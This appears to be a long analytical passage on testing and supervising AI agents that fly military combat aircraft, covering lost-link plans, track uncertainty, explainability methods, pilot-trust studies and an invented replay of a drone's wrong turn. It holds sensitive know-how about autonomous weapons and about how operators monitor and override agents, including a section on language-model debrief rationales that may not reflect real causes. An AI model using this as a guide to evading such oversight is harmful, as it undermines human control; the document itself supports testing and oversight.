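If the link fails, the operator can no longer intervene, so the aircraft has to detect the failure itself. Links often drop for a moment, so engineers set a waiting time before the lost-link plan starts. A short wait causes needless aborts, while a long one lets the agent keep flying when nobody can stop it. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 6,750 feet during a ten-second wait. If it then turns with the 8,200-foot radius from the earlier boundary example, it could travel nearly 15,000 feet towards the boundary after the link failed. The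 team has to keep at least that distance, about two and a half nautical miles, between the planned manoeuvres and anything the aircraft must not reach.

Reserved airspace partly makes up for the lack of a pilot watching for other traffic, since it keeps uninvolved aircraft away from the drone. The crewed aircraft in the trial still share that airspace, so the team can agree on headings for them and the drone before take-off. If someone calls a stop or the link fails, the drone turns to one heading and the crewed jet to another, each at its own altitude. The crewed pilot doesn't have to guess what the drone will do. With headings 30 degrees apart, two aircraft at 400 knots separate at about 350 feet per second once they have finished turning. But a heading that is safe when the drone is on the jet's right may send it across the front of the jet when it is on the left, so the plan has to change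 with the drone's position or restrict where it can fly.

If a drone loses its link during a trial, the safest plan is nearly always to stop the task and go home. In a war, an enemy will try to jam the link, and a drone that goes home whenever this happens would be of little use. The service may therefore want the mission autonomy to continue without the link. If so, the trial has to include runs in which the team deliberately cuts the link and the agent carries on, inside reserved airspace, while the team keeps a second link open for emergencies.

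Over the course of the 2026 drone flights, supervision moved steadily away from the test engineers. People on the ground sent orders to the YFQ-42A, and in April ordinary airmen operated the YFQ-44A. In October an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A from the air. ExecutiveGov reports that the pilot sent broad tactical orders to a single drone and its software determined how to execute them. The drone performed dynamic manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to the same report.

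The demonstration showed that the F-22 pilot could send an order to an uncrewed jet and get a response. ExecutiveGov doesn't report how many orders the pilot sent, how well the drone carried them out, or whether a neural network chose the manoeuvres. The F-22 pilot can't replace the safety pilot, because someone flying a fighter can notice that a drone has gone the wrong way but can't watch its every turn. The trial therefore needs a separate person with the authority to stop the drone, and everyone has to know whose order takes precedence if that person and the F-22 pilot disagree.

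### What AIR has to test beyond visual range

DARPA's successor to ACE, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), will use the VENOM F-16s to test agents in multi-aircraft combat beyond visual range. Search describes AIR's aim as air combat by multiple agents under "partial observability, concept drift and uncertainty". Partial observability means an agent sees only some of what matters. Concept drift means the relationships it learned in training stop holding, for example because the enemy has changed tactics. Valpiani, who ran AIR until July 2026 after moving from the Test Pilot School, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI performs and whether people can trust it in such conditions.

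In the early X-62A dogfights, the agent had its opponent's true position. Beyond visual range it has a track, an estimate that software builds from sensor readings. The track may be out of date or may not correspond to a real aircraft. Its accuracy can also be uneven, because an infrared sensor measures direction much more accurately than distance. At 40 nautical miles, a direction error of a thousandth of a radian puts the target about 240 feet to one side, while a 20 percent error in distance puts it eight nautical miles too near or too far. An agent that treats both measurements as equally reliable may fire far too early.

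A test team can tell bad sensing from bad decisions if it records the target's true position, the track the agent received and the command the agent gave. Suppose the agent turns away from a target it should have attacked. If the track was eight miles off, the turn may have been sensible given that track, but if the track was accurate, the policy is the more likely cause. This check is possible only in trials, because the true position has to come from instruments on the target, and an enemy won't share that data.

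The team can then repeat the same engagement with worse information, for example by delaying the track by five seconds and then ten, removing it for half a minute, or merging two targets into one. The Gripen team did a simple version of this when it cut off the command data. A good agent should become more cautious as its information gets worse. One that flies as before may be ignoring the uncertainty, and it could perform well until it receives a false track.

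If the software reports confidence levels, the team can check those as well. When it gives an area that should contain the target 90 percent of the time, the target should be inside on about 90 of 100 independent checks. If the target is inside on only 70, the software is overconfident, and any policy that relies on its estimates will take more risk than its designers intended.

Concept drift is harder to stage. The opposing pilots would have to change their tactics without telling the developers, and the team would have to wait to retrain the agent until it had measured how much worse the old version did against the new tactics. When several agents fly together, each may have different information about the fight. Two of them could chase the same target and leave another unengaged, or turn towards each other because neither has an up-to-date track of its partner.

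Even a live trial will depend partly on simulation, because the aircraft won't fire real missiles at crewed opponents. A computer calculates whether each simulated missile hits, using a model of its speed, range and seeker. If the model slightly overstates the missile's range, agents that fire early will appear to win, and training on those results will teach them to fire even earlier. AIR's testers will have to vary the missile model between runs to find out which victories depend on its assumptions.

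## What operators can see of a decision and what explanations add

A test team that has ruled out bad sensor data as the cause of a strange command still won't know why the policy gave it.

Suppose an agent is chasing another aircraft, which is 20 degrees to its left and has begun to turn left. The agent banks left. It may be turning to get behind the target, or it may have learned to turn left whenever it is flying fast, wherever the target is. Both policies would look the same on this flight, but if the target were on the right, only the first would follow it.

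### What operators can observe

Any well-instrumented aircraft can record its own motion, the agent's inputs and commands, and any interventions. Some designs also show the agent's selected behaviour, a planned path, the probability of each action or an estimate of future reward. None of this information is enough on its own to explain why the agent chose a particular manoeuvre.

| Signal | What it shows about the left turn | What it leaves open |
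|---|---|---|
| Motion | The aircraft banked 50 degrees and lost some speed | Whether the policy, the autopilot or a gust caused it |
| Inputs | The target's position and speed, as the agent received them | Which inputs affected the command |
| Commands | The policy asked for 50 degrees of bank | Why it asked |
| Interventions | The safety layer did not change the command | Whether the command was a good one |
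| Selected behaviour | An "attack" network was in control | Why the software selected it |
| Planned path | The software expects to end up behind the target | Why it prefers that path |
| Action probabilities | 70 percent for turning left, 30 percent for flying on | Whether turning left was right |
| Estimated future reward | 7 for turning left, 6 for flying on | What the totals consist of, and whether they are accurate |

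Operators can easily mistake the probabilities for the chance that an action is correct. If the agent picks its actions at random according to these probabilities, 70 percent means only that it would turn left about seven times out of ten from this position. A policy can give 99 percent to a terrible action, especially in a situation unlike those it was trained on.

Many policies, including the dogfighting networks that Pope and colleagues built, also have no plan to display. To show a pilot where such an agent will be in three seconds, software has to simulate the next 150 cycles of the policy and the aircraft and predict what the opponent will do. The forecast will be wrong if the opponent does something else.

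### What crews have had on their displays

No public account describes what, if anything, the cockpit tablet in HAVE REMY, the Gripen E's displays or the equipment for directing the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A showed about why the agent manoeuvred as it did.

More is public about an experimental display from DARPA's ACE programme. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021) reports that the software company SoarTech led the first phase of the programme's research on pilots' trust, with Collins Aerospace, Raytheon and the University of Iowa. SoarTech's Glenn Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, describes a head-mounted display that his team built in virtual reality. It was for a pilot who handles other tasks while an agent fights, and it added three cues to the usual flight data:

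- a scale that showed whether the agent judged its situation offensive, neutral or defensive, and which way the fight was going
- an estimate of the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, which a separate program would base on the agent's record in similar situations
- a marker for the direction and strength of the coming turn, with a spoken warning if the predicted g was high

Pilots found the situation scale useful, though some wanted it only when the agent was on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to compute, and Taylor thought the estimate would be useful only if it was reliable. The manoeuvre marker wasn't fully working when the pilots tried it. The team expected it to be more useful in real flight, where pilots feel g-forces.

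During the left turn, this display might show "offensive", a 75 percent chance of winning and a hard turn to the left. The pilot could brace for the turn and decide whether to keep watching, but wouldn't learn what caused it. In the middle of a fight, the pilot may not need to know the cause. A literature review by USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, calls it crucial for automation to keep pilots informed of its current and imminent decisions and actions.

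Taylor also found that the display depended heavily on what each agent's developer could supply, and that different agents did not produce equivalent data. On combat drones that switch between two companies' software in flight, the situation scale could therefore disappear or change meaning after the switch.

### Which inputs affected the command

Input attribution assigns each input a share of the resulting command. A common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Engineers replace some of the inputs with typical values and record how the command changes.

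To keep the arithmetic short, assume that only two inputs matter for the left turn, the target's bearing and the target's own turn:

| Inputs left at their real values | Left bank the policy commands |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0° |
| Bearing only | 30° |
| Target's turn only | 10° |
| Both | 50° |

Restoring the bearing adds 30 degrees if it comes first and 40 if it comes second. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

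bearing: ½ (30 − 0) + ½ (50 − 10) = 35°

target's turn: ½ (10 − 0) + ½ (50 − 30) = 15°

The two shares add up to the 50 degrees the policy commanded, so the bearing accounts for most of the turn. A network with 30 inputs has about a billion such combinations, so practical tools estimate the values from a sample. *Explainable deep reinforcement learning* (2026) applies one such tool, Kernel SHAP, to neural networks that control the attitude of a simulated flying-wing aircraft. It tracks each input's share over time and interprets the results using flight dynamics. This setting suits the method because engineers know which way a controller should push when the nose rises too far, whereas they have no such reference for a dogfight.

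When an engineer removes an input to explain a command, the result also depends on the value that replaces it. A zero might mean that a sensor has no reading or that the target is at distance zero, and the network receives the same number in both cases. In *Application of self-play reinforcement learning and explainable decision tree*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem when they trained air-combat agents with incomplete information about the enemy. The agent won 88 percent of its simulated fights when they filled gaps with earlier data or the initial state, but 76 percent when they used zeros. Their experiment concerned training, not attribution, but both require choosing a replacement value.

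### A decision tree that imitates the policy

Engineers can also run the policy through many fights, record what it did in each situation, and fit a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) to predict its actions. For the left turn, the path through the tree might be: no enemy missile is approaching, the target is in view, and it is between 5 and 30 degrees to the left, so turn left. Anyone can read this path, unlike the policy's 430,000 weights.

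Wang and colleagues built an explainable tree model from 16 features, including the relative distance and height of the enemy aircraft and whether an enemy missile's radar was on. The agent's choices were already fairly coarse. It selected one of five manoeuvres, turned its radar on or off, and decided whether to launch a missile. They then had the tree fight in place of the network, against the same expert-designed strategy:

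| | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Decision tree | 86% | 5% | 9% |

The tree won almost as often as the network but lost more than twice as often. If each set contained only 100 fights, luck could explain the difference in losses. The scores don't show whether the tree made the same decisions as the network, because two pilots can win equally often with different tactics. To find out, engineers would need to measure how often the tree and the network choose the same action in the same situation.

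Even a decision tree that agrees closely with the policy can mislead. If it agrees on 95 percent of cycles in a 300-second fight, it disagrees for a total of 15 seconds, which could decide the fight. This problem disappears if the tree itself flies the aircraft, because the path through the tree is then how the software reached its command. For a task with a few coarse choices, a programme might reasonably accept a few more losses in return for rules that reviewers can read.

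### Named behaviours and inferred intentions

A hierarchical policy, such as Pope and colleagues' agent, makes part of its decision visible. A display could accurately show that an attack network was in control during the left turn. But it wouldn't show why the selecting network chose the attack network, or whether the attack network was doing what its name suggests. The label could also change ten times a second, and Taylor found that displays have to slow such changes to a rate people can follow.

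*Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) describes an agent that picks from a list of basic flight manoeuvres and succeeded in 85.75 percent of simulated dogfights. According to the paper, earlier work gave only simple reasons for its agents' behaviour, such as "more aggressive". The paper adds a detailed post hoc interpretation, but engineers still have to find out why the agent picked a particular manoeuvre.

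The claim that has attracted the most attention comes from Northwestern Polytechnical University in China. Chen's South China Morning Post article, *Breaking the black box*, reported that the university's air-combat system can explain its decisions to humans and share its motives, and that China had thereby solved a problem that had baffled militaries for years. Inquirer Tech's *Chinese air combat AI can explain its actions* repeated the story in May 2024, and iHLS's *No More Blackbox* repeated it with the caution "if this claim is true".

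Inquirer Tech credits the system to Zhang Dong, who co-wrote *Decision-making method for air combat maneuver based on explainable reinforcement learning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), almost certainly the underlying paper. The paper's claims are more modest than Inquirer Tech's. The researchers calculate how important each decision was and use a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that updates probabilities as a situation develops, to estimate the intention behind a manoeuvre. They then use the results to revise the agent's reward and training. They tested the method in simulation.

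A simplified version of the left turn shows what such a model can tell an operator. Suppose it starts with attack and escape equally likely, and that an attacker would turn towards the target 80 percent of the time and an escaping aircraft 20 percent. After the turn,

P(attack) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

This is a sensible reading of the aircraft's movement, but the calculation doesn't use the policy's weights. It would still give 80 percent if a human pilot flew the same path. It would also give 80 percent for "attack" if the agent turns left whenever it is flying fast, even though the target didn't affect its turn.

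The university's later work examines the policy more directly. *A Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Interpretable Method for Intelligent Air Combat* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first uses a Bayesian network to find the important moments in a flight path. It describes ten types of manoeuvre by changes in speed, heading and height. In a climb, for example, speed falls and height rises while the heading stays constant. It then uses Shapley values to measure how much each input contributed at those moments, and checks the results in simulations with inputs removed. This gives engineers much better grounds for an explanation than an intention label does. It is still far from enabling an aircraft to explain its decisions to its pilot, which the press reports implied was possible.

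### Splitting the expected reward

An agent's reward is often a sum of separate terms, and engineers can keep the terms apart when they estimate future reward. If r is the reward per step and Q(s, a) is the total that the agent expects after taking action a in situation s, then

r = r_rules + r_position + r_energy

Q(s, a) = Q_rules(s, a) + Q_position(s, a) + Q_energy(s, a)

The second line follows from the first because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. All three estimates have to be based on the same future behaviour. If the energy estimate were based on the agent only saving energy from then on, the parts would no longer add up to the total.

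With invented values, the left turn might look like this:

| | Turn left | Fly on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule risk | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Position | +6 | +3 | +3 |
| Energy | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | +1 |

When the aircraft turns left, it loses some energy and moves closer to the airspace boundary, but the gain in position outweighs both. An operator can also see that the decision was close, because if the true rule risk was −3, turning left would total only 5 and the agent should have flown on. An engineer who thinks the agent flew too near the boundary therefore knows to check the rule-risk estimate first.

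In *Towards Global Explainability of Artificial Intelligence Agent Tactics in Close Air Combat*, Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues (2024) apply reward decomposition to agents in many tactical situations. They report that it identifies strengths and weaknesses in the agents' tactics and recommend it for debugging. Debugging seems a better use of the method than explaining single turns to a pilot. An agent that always gives up energy for position may have a badly balanced reward, which engineers can correct before the agent flies.

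*Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (Kar, Dey and colleagues, 2025) makes a simpler comparison, between the reward for the action the agent chose and the rewards for the alternatives. The agent had to reach a target while fighting or evading an enemy, and it completed more than 80 percent of its tasks. The experiment used Pygame, a toolkit for writing simple games, so it is weak evidence of how the method would work on a detailed aircraft model.

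The values explain the decision directly only if the agent uses them to choose its action. Some agents do, calculating a total for each action and choosing the action with the highest total. Pope and colleagues' training method used one network to estimate future reward and another to issue commands. The command network learns from the estimates but doesn't use them in flight, so its command can differ from the action with the highest estimated reward. Even when the two match, the table doesn't show why the network valued the left turn's position at 6.

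### Reading the network's activations

A probe looks for information inside the network. Engineers record the activity of its hidden neurons at many moments, then train a small model to predict something from it, such as whether the aircraft will reach the airspace boundary within 20 seconds. With h for the list of activities, a typical probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where w and b are numbers fitted to the recordings and p is the estimated probability. If p rises to 0.9 just before the left turn and the boundary really is that close, the network contains information about the boundary.

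Finding the boundary's position in the hidden neurons with a probe doesn't show that the policy used it. The position may be among the policy's inputs, in which case the hidden neurons would probably carry some trace of it anyway. A probe can also find patterns that aren't there. One that reads all 12,288 neurons in one of Pope and colleagues' networks has so many adjustable weights that it could fit almost any labels on a few thousand recorded moments, including random ones, so engineers have to test it on flights not used to fit it. Air-combat researchers seem to have published little on probes, perhaps because other methods produce results that pilots can read more easily.

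### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A faithful explanation identifies what actually caused the command. Engineers can test for this by using the explanation to predict what the policy would do in a slightly different situation, then running the policy to check the prediction. They can do this on the ground, without another flight, by changing the recorded inputs and feeding them to the same version of the network.

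| Explanation of the left turn | Change | What should happen if it is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| The target's bearing accounts for most of the bank | Put the target straight ahead | The bank command falls from 50° to about 10° |
| The tree turns left when the target is 5 to 30 degrees to the left | Put the target at 4 degrees, then at 6 | The policy turns left only at 6 |
| Position outweighed rule risk and energy | Give both actions a position score of 3 | The agent flies on, since the totals are now 4 and 6 |
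| The network was responding to the boundary | Shift the neurons' activity as if the boundary were further away | The bank command changes as it would if the boundary had really moved |

The bearing's Shapley value is 35 degrees, but the expected drop in the attribution test is 40 degrees. The test removes the bearing and keeps the target's turn, while the Shapley value averages the bearing's effect over different orders of adding the inputs. An engineer who expected a drop of exactly 35 degrees might reject a sound explanation.

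One success could be luck, so engineers should repeat the test at many moments and include a comparison. Suppose that changing the three inputs the method ranks highest moves the bank command by 35 degrees on average. The ranking is informative if changing three randomly chosen inputs moves the command by only 8 degrees, but useless if that also moves it by about 35. The changed situations also have to be physically possible. If an engineer changes the target's bearing but leaves its coordinates the same, the network receives contradictory inputs that never occurred in training, and engineers can learn little about the original turn from its response.

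Engineers should also run the explanation method on a network of the same shape with random weights, which has learned nothing about combat. If the method gives much the same explanation for the same inputs, the explanation must come from the inputs or the method. To test a model that infers intentions only from motion, engineers can instead have it label the flights of a policy that ignores the target. The model fails if it confidently labels them as attacks.

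How to interpret results like those of Xiong and colleagues depends on how the input was removed. Removing an input from a trained policy shows whether that policy depended on it. Training a new policy without the input shows whether the task can be learned without it, though the new policy may have found a substitute. Only the first test helps explain what an aircraft did on a past flight.

### Why a written rationale may not be the reason

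If a crew debriefed the agent through a large language model, as the Experimental Operations Unit hopes to do, the explanation might be that the agent turned left to get behind the target while staying inside the boundary. A pilot would find this convincing because a pilot would have given the same explanation.

The policy that flew the turn produced only commands. The language model wrote the explanation afterwards from the data the software gave it, generating words that fit that data and resemble explanations in its training text. If the model saw only the flight path, it would write much the same explanation whether the agent turned left to chase the target or because it always turns left at high speed.

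Developers could reduce the problem by restricting the language model to results that engineers can check. The model could translate the reward table into a sentence, such as "position outweighed boundary risk by 3 points to 1", and show the figures alongside. It could also report whether the command changed when the software moved the target. Crews could test the debriefing tool on flights where engineers already know what caused the aircraft's behavior, including some where the obvious tactical explanation is wrong.

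### What measurements of pilots' trust show

Explanations are supposed to help people rely on an agent when it deserves it and take over when it doesn't. Taylor gives a definition of this from earlier research. P_auto is the agent's chance of success, P_man is the pilot's own chance, and P_trust is what the pilot believes the agent's chance to be:

over-trust: P_trust > P_man > P_auto

under-trust: P_trust < P_man < P_auto

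A pilot who believes the agent would win 80 percent of fights from a given position trusts it too much if it would actually win 40 percent and the pilot would win 60. To detect this, researchers have to measure both the agent's actual ability and the pilot's opinion of it.

DARPA's *Air Combat Evolution* describes methods to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" pilots' trust. Calibrating trust can conflict with increasing it, because calibrating a pilot's trust in a poor agent means lowering it. Taylor acknowledges that a display must sometimes prompt the pilot to trust the system less.

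The most direct measurements come from the University of Iowa, where DARPA had pilots fly in instrumented L-29 jets. Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, studied nine pilots over nine live-flight scenarios. Each pilot worked on a mission-management task while monitoring an agent that controlled the jet in a dogfight. The researchers recorded when pilots disconnected the agent, how their attention moved between the agent and the task, and their workload. These measures can show in real time that a pilot has stopped watching, but not whether the pilot was right to stop. Highland and colleagues left classifying trust as appropriate, excessive or insufficient for later work.

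*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), partly funded by ACE, tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention between the agent and other tasks. With the system on, pilots performed better overall, worked less hard and trusted the agent more. The performance gain is useful, but the increase in trust is harder to interpret because the agents were only simulated to be in control during the live manoeuvres. More trust may be appropriate if an agent is reliable but could be dangerous if it fails one time in ten.

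Questionnaires are even weaker evidence. In a USAARL experiment, aviators who generally trusted automation also trusted the system they were using, but neither kind of trust predicted how much they used it. Those who used it more scored higher on the task, by about one point for every 10 percent increase in use. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) plots the trust of two test pilots and three engineers during flight tests on a scale from 0 to 1. They gave these ratings afterwards, while reviewing the data, when they already knew how each test had turned out.

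Some evidence suggests that information about an agent can help people judge it. Taylor cites a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which users calibrated their trust better when they could see a system's changing confidence than when they knew only its overall reliability. In a 2020 study by Okamura and Yamada, people given any of four kinds of cue did better than those given none. These were cues about how far to trust a system, not explanations of why it acted, so the results support Taylor's display more than they support reward tables or input attribution.

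Nobody seems to have published the experiment that would settle the matter for combat pilots. It would show them recordings of good and bad actions by a learned agent, with and without explanations, and ask which actions they would allow. The invented results below show why the researchers would need both kinds of action. The last column uses d′, a standard measure of how well people tell two things apart:

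d′ = z(share of good actions allowed) − z(share of bad actions allowed)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve.

| | Good actions allowed | Bad actions allowed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 40% | 1.1 |
| Persuasive explanation | 95% | 75% | 1.0 |
| Informative explanation | 90% | 20% | 2.1 |

The persuasive explanation nearly doubles the number of bad actions pilots allow, and they tell good actions from bad slightly less well with it than with no explanation. It would still look best in a study that included only good actions, and pilots would probably say that it increased their trust. Researchers should also include some deliberately false explanations to see whether pilots notice.

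### Whether crews need an explanation

People who want explanations to be a condition of use can cite the Pentagon's rule that technology in autonomous weapons be explainable by relevant personnel. They can also argue that an operator who is responsible for an aircraft needs a reason to let it continue a strange turn. The test pilot who wrote in War on the Rocks warns that, without guidance, operators under stress will reject anything they don't understand. *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* reports on interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots, who said that after a serious lapse they would want to understand a machine teammate's processing before trusting it again. They also worried that they might not be able to understand it.

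Sceptics can reply that today's methods can't reliably provide faithful explanations. A rule that demands an explanation for every action would be easy to satisfy with fluent text, which would leave crews worse off than admitting ignorance. Air forces also let human pilots fly without a faithful account of what happens in their brains, and pilots can be wrong when they explain their actions in a debrief. But instructors know a great deal about how human pilots fail, because they have trained thousands of them and can fail in the same ways themselves, whereas they have no such experience with a new network.

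The case for relying on behaviour is that crews ultimately care about what the aircraft does. If an agent has passed many independent tests and a proven safety layer limits it, its reasons may not matter. The X-62A dogfights went ahead on roughly this basis, with safety pilots as a backup. The objection is that such evidence covers only the tested conditions. An enemy will seek out others, and a clean test record doesn't show engineers where to look or what to repair after a failure.

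The case for relying on behavioural tests is stronger when an agent will fly a familiar task inside its tested operating domain, and the Pentagon should not delay such flights because it lacks an explanation. The case is weaker when a service wants to extend the domain or correct a fault, but even then an explanation is most useful as a guide to further testing. If input attribution suggests that an agent turned left more because of speed than because of the target's bearing, the team should put the target on the right and see which way the agent turns.

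## Tracing and judging an unexpected manoeuvre

When an aircraft makes an unexpected manoeuvre, the operator has seconds to decide whether to let it continue. Engineers can trace the cause later using recordings.

The clearest public case comes from Maj. Greg Search, the test pilot who proposed the agent manual. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, published by War on the Rocks on 1 September, Search (2026) describes the first live flight in which the drones' "autonomy core" controlled an aircraft. The agent had to hold an altitude and an airspeed and work out which way to turn to stay inside an area drawn on a map. This task is easy for a human or an ordinary autopilot. When the aircraft made what Search calls an "inappropriate turn", he commanded it to a heading that the team had planned before the flight. This reduced the risk that it would turn unexpectedly again and hit another aircraft.

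Search doesn't name the aircraft or the software company, and he doesn't explain the turn. He was the first Air Force pilot to operate the YFQ-42A, but it is unclear whether he was controlling one at the time. He writes that he was standing by to override the agent "last fall", in 2025, but General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) dates the YFQ-42A's first semi-autonomous mission to February 2026. The turn may have happened on another aircraft or on a later flight.

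### From the override to the retest

A team that wants to know why an aircraft turned could work through these steps:

1. Make the aircraft safe. Send it to a heading and altitude that the team checked before take-off, and end the test point.
2. Preserve the evidence. Copy the recordings from the aircraft and the ground station before anyone restarts a computer, and identify the software version that flew.
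3. Replay the recorded inputs through that version and check that it gives the same commands.
4. Find the first layer whose output was wrong for the input it received.
5. Change one fact about the situation at a time and see which changes alter the behaviour.
6. Search other flights and the simulator for similar cases.
7. Classify the cause.
8. Fix it.
9. Retest the original case, similar cases and the regression set, then fly a mild test point.

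Retraining changes a policy's behaviour in many situations at once, so the turn may disappear for reasons unrelated to its cause and come back in a slightly different area. A team under pressure will still be tempted to go straight from the first step to the eighth, by retraining the policy and checking that the turn has gone.

The second step is easy to get wrong when software changes quickly. The X-62A team revised its agents daily and could sometimes load one after take-off. If engineers who work this way keep poor records, they may spend a week studying a version that was not flying the aircraft.

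### What the recording has to contain

| Record | Why engineers need it |
|---|---|
| The network's inputs, exactly as it received them | Any scaling or rounding before the network can change the command |
| Raw sensor readings and, on a test range, true positions | They separate bad sensing from bad decisions |
| The arrival time of every message, on one clock | A reading that arrives a cycle late changes the input |
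| A digital fingerprint of the weights and settings | It identifies the version that flew |
| Random seeds and the contents of any internal memory | Engineers cannot rerun some policies without them |
| The command that left each layer, and the movement of the control surfaces | They show where the behaviour first went wrong |
| The operator's orders, the map area as loaded, and the operator's display | They reveal a mistaken order or a misleading screen |

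Storage limits don't justify leaving out the inputs. An agent that receives 100 four-byte numbers 50 times a second takes in 72 megabytes an hour. One that reads live sensor data at 10 megabits a second takes in 4.5 gigabytes an hour, which is still manageable.

A 2014 crash of the British Army's Watchkeeper drone shows why the record should include the crew's display. Watchkeeper has no learned policy, but investigators documented its accidents in detail. According to FlightGlobal, turbulence led the computer to register a touchdown while the drone was still in the air. The drone pitched its nose down, as it would after landing, and dived into the ground. The system indicated to the crew that the aircraft had landed, so an investigator with only their display would have found a normal landing. The crew learned of the crash from a call on the control tower's radio frequency.

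### When the replay does not match

If a replay reproduces the recorded commands, engineers can be fairly confident that they have the right version of the policy and the inputs that mattered. A match doesn't show that the commands were sensible, because a policy can repeat a mistake exactly.

If the commands differ, engineers should find out why before looking any further for a tactical reason for the manoeuvre, because otherwise any later experiment would be on a system that behaves differently from the one that flew. The pattern of the mismatch helps them find the cause.

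- Tiny differences throughout suggest that the ground computer rounds its arithmetic differently.
- Large differences from the first cycle suggest the wrong version, or inputs in the wrong units or order.
- A close match that suddenly breaks suggests a lost or late message, or a fault in the flight computer.
- Differences that vary from one replay to the next suggest a policy that draws its actions at random, with a seed that nobody saved.

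In the last case, engineers can still calculate how likely the policy was to issue the recorded command. If it gave a hard left turn a probability of 30 percent, the turn was ordinary behaviour for that policy. If the probability was one in a million, they should suspect a missing input or a computer fault before they attribute the turn to chance.

A failed replay doesn't rule out the policy as the cause either, so the report should list the manoeuvre as "unexplained". Until better recordings exist, the team should restrict the aircraft to conditions in which a repeat would be harmless.

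### Finding the layer

Engineers trace the data from the sensors to the control surfaces and check at each layer whether the output was right for the input. They do this because a sound layer can behave very strangely when it receives bad data. In February 2017, ice formed in a Watchkeeper drone's pitot head, the probe that measures airspeed. According to Janes, this eventually disrupted the flight controls and the drone stalled. The first error was in the probe, although the movement of the control surfaces would have suggested a fault in the flight controls.

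Checking the interface, the safety filter and the autopilot is largely routine. At the interface, engineers compare what one program sent with what the next received, including units, signs and the order of the numbers. At the safety filter, they compare the command that went in with the one that came out, and at the autopilot, they compare the bank angle ordered with the bank angle flown.

The policy is harder to check because nobody has written down the right output for each input. Engineers have to judge its command against the requirements and the simulator's prediction. It makes sense to check the policy last, since a unit error takes minutes to rule out and a dispute about tactics can go on for months.

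### An invented replay of a wrong turn

The following case is invented. It uses Search's task, but nobody has published data from his flight, and the real cause may have been quite different.

A drone flies east at 400 knots inside a patrol area and has to turn back before the eastern edge. Its turning radius is 2.5 kilometres (8,200 feet), so a half-turn needs 5 kilometres of room to one side. The drone has 9 kilometres to the south but only 4.2 to the north, where the area's north-east corner is cut off at an angle. The agent turns left, to the north, which would take the drone 800 metres over the boundary. The operator sends the drone to the planned heading.

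The replay reproduces the command, a 60-degree bank to the left. The recorded position was accurate, the map area arrived intact, the filter had not yet acted, and the autopilot flew the commanded bank. The policy is the remaining possible source, so engineers start changing the situation presented to it.

| Change to the recorded situation | Command |
|---|---|
| None | Left, 60° |
| No wind | Left, 60° |
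| Speed 20 knots lower | Left, 58° |
| Altitude 1,000 feet higher | Left, 60° |
| One boundary corner moved 500 metres | Right, 60° |
| Same area, but with its corners listed in a different order | Left, 60° |
| North-east corner restored, making the area a rectangle | Right, 60° |

The corner clearly affects which way the policy turns. That alone isn't a fault, because a sound policy also has to switch between left and right turns somewhere, roughly where both sides have equal room. Here the south has far more room both before and after the 500-metre change, so the policy should have turned right both times.

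The last two rows narrow down the cause. Listing the corners in a different order does not reverse the turn, so engineers have less reason to suspect the way the interface describes the area. The area's shape does affect the turn. Engineers then run 5,000 simulated patrols in rectangles and 5,000 in areas with a corner cut off. The policy never turns the wrong way in the rectangles, but it does in 260 of the patrols in the other areas, or about 5 percent. The training records contain only rectangles, so the most likely cause is an out-of-distribution input, a situation unlike those in the policy's training data.

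Changing one thing at a time has limits. Each change should be to one physical fact, and the software must recalculate every input that depends on it. Moving a corner, for example, also changes its distance and bearing. The method can also miss a cause when another condition would produce the same manoeuvre. Suppose the policy turns left if the corner is close or if the speed is high, and both are true. Changing either one alone does not stop the turn, so an engineer might conclude that neither matters. Changing inputs in pairs can catch such cases, and a computer can test all 435 pairs of 30 inputs in moments.

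The replay is also valid only up to the first changed command. If the simulated drone banks right where the real one banked left, the rest of the recording no longer matches the simulated flight, and engineers have to rely on the simulator from there, despite its modelling errors.

### Searching for similar cases

The Watchkeeper drone's history shows that a narrow repair can leave related faults in place. The drone relied on software to infer from altitude and acceleration whether it had landed. After a second crash, The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) quoted Air Marshal Dick Garwood, then head of the Defence Safety Authority. He accepted the inquiry's view that flying with the flawed logic carried an "undefined safety risk" unless someone could show that no other conditions would trigger a false touchdown. In June 2018, a different Watchkeeper's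 computer failed to register a real landing.

Garwood's test may be impossible for a neural network to pass completely, but engineers can still look for the fault beyond the conditions where they found it. In the invented case, they would vary the size and angle of the missing corner, search past flights for patrols near such corners, and use adaptive stress testing to find the most likely failures. They might also try to prove that, within some small region, the policy always turns towards the larger space.

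A search also helps the service decide what to do with the other drones. If the fault occurs only in areas with a cut-off corner, the rest of the fleet can keep flying in rectangular areas while engineers work on it.

### Six kinds of cause

| Class | Meaning | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound but unexpected | The manoeuvre meets the requirements and serves the order | A drone turns the long way round to keep its sensor on a target | Tell the crews and leave the policy alone |
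| Wrong requirement | The policy did what people asked, but they asked for the wrong thing | A crew wants the edge of an area patrolled, but the order only requires the drone to stay inside, so it cuts the corner | Rewrite the requirement, then retrain if necessary |
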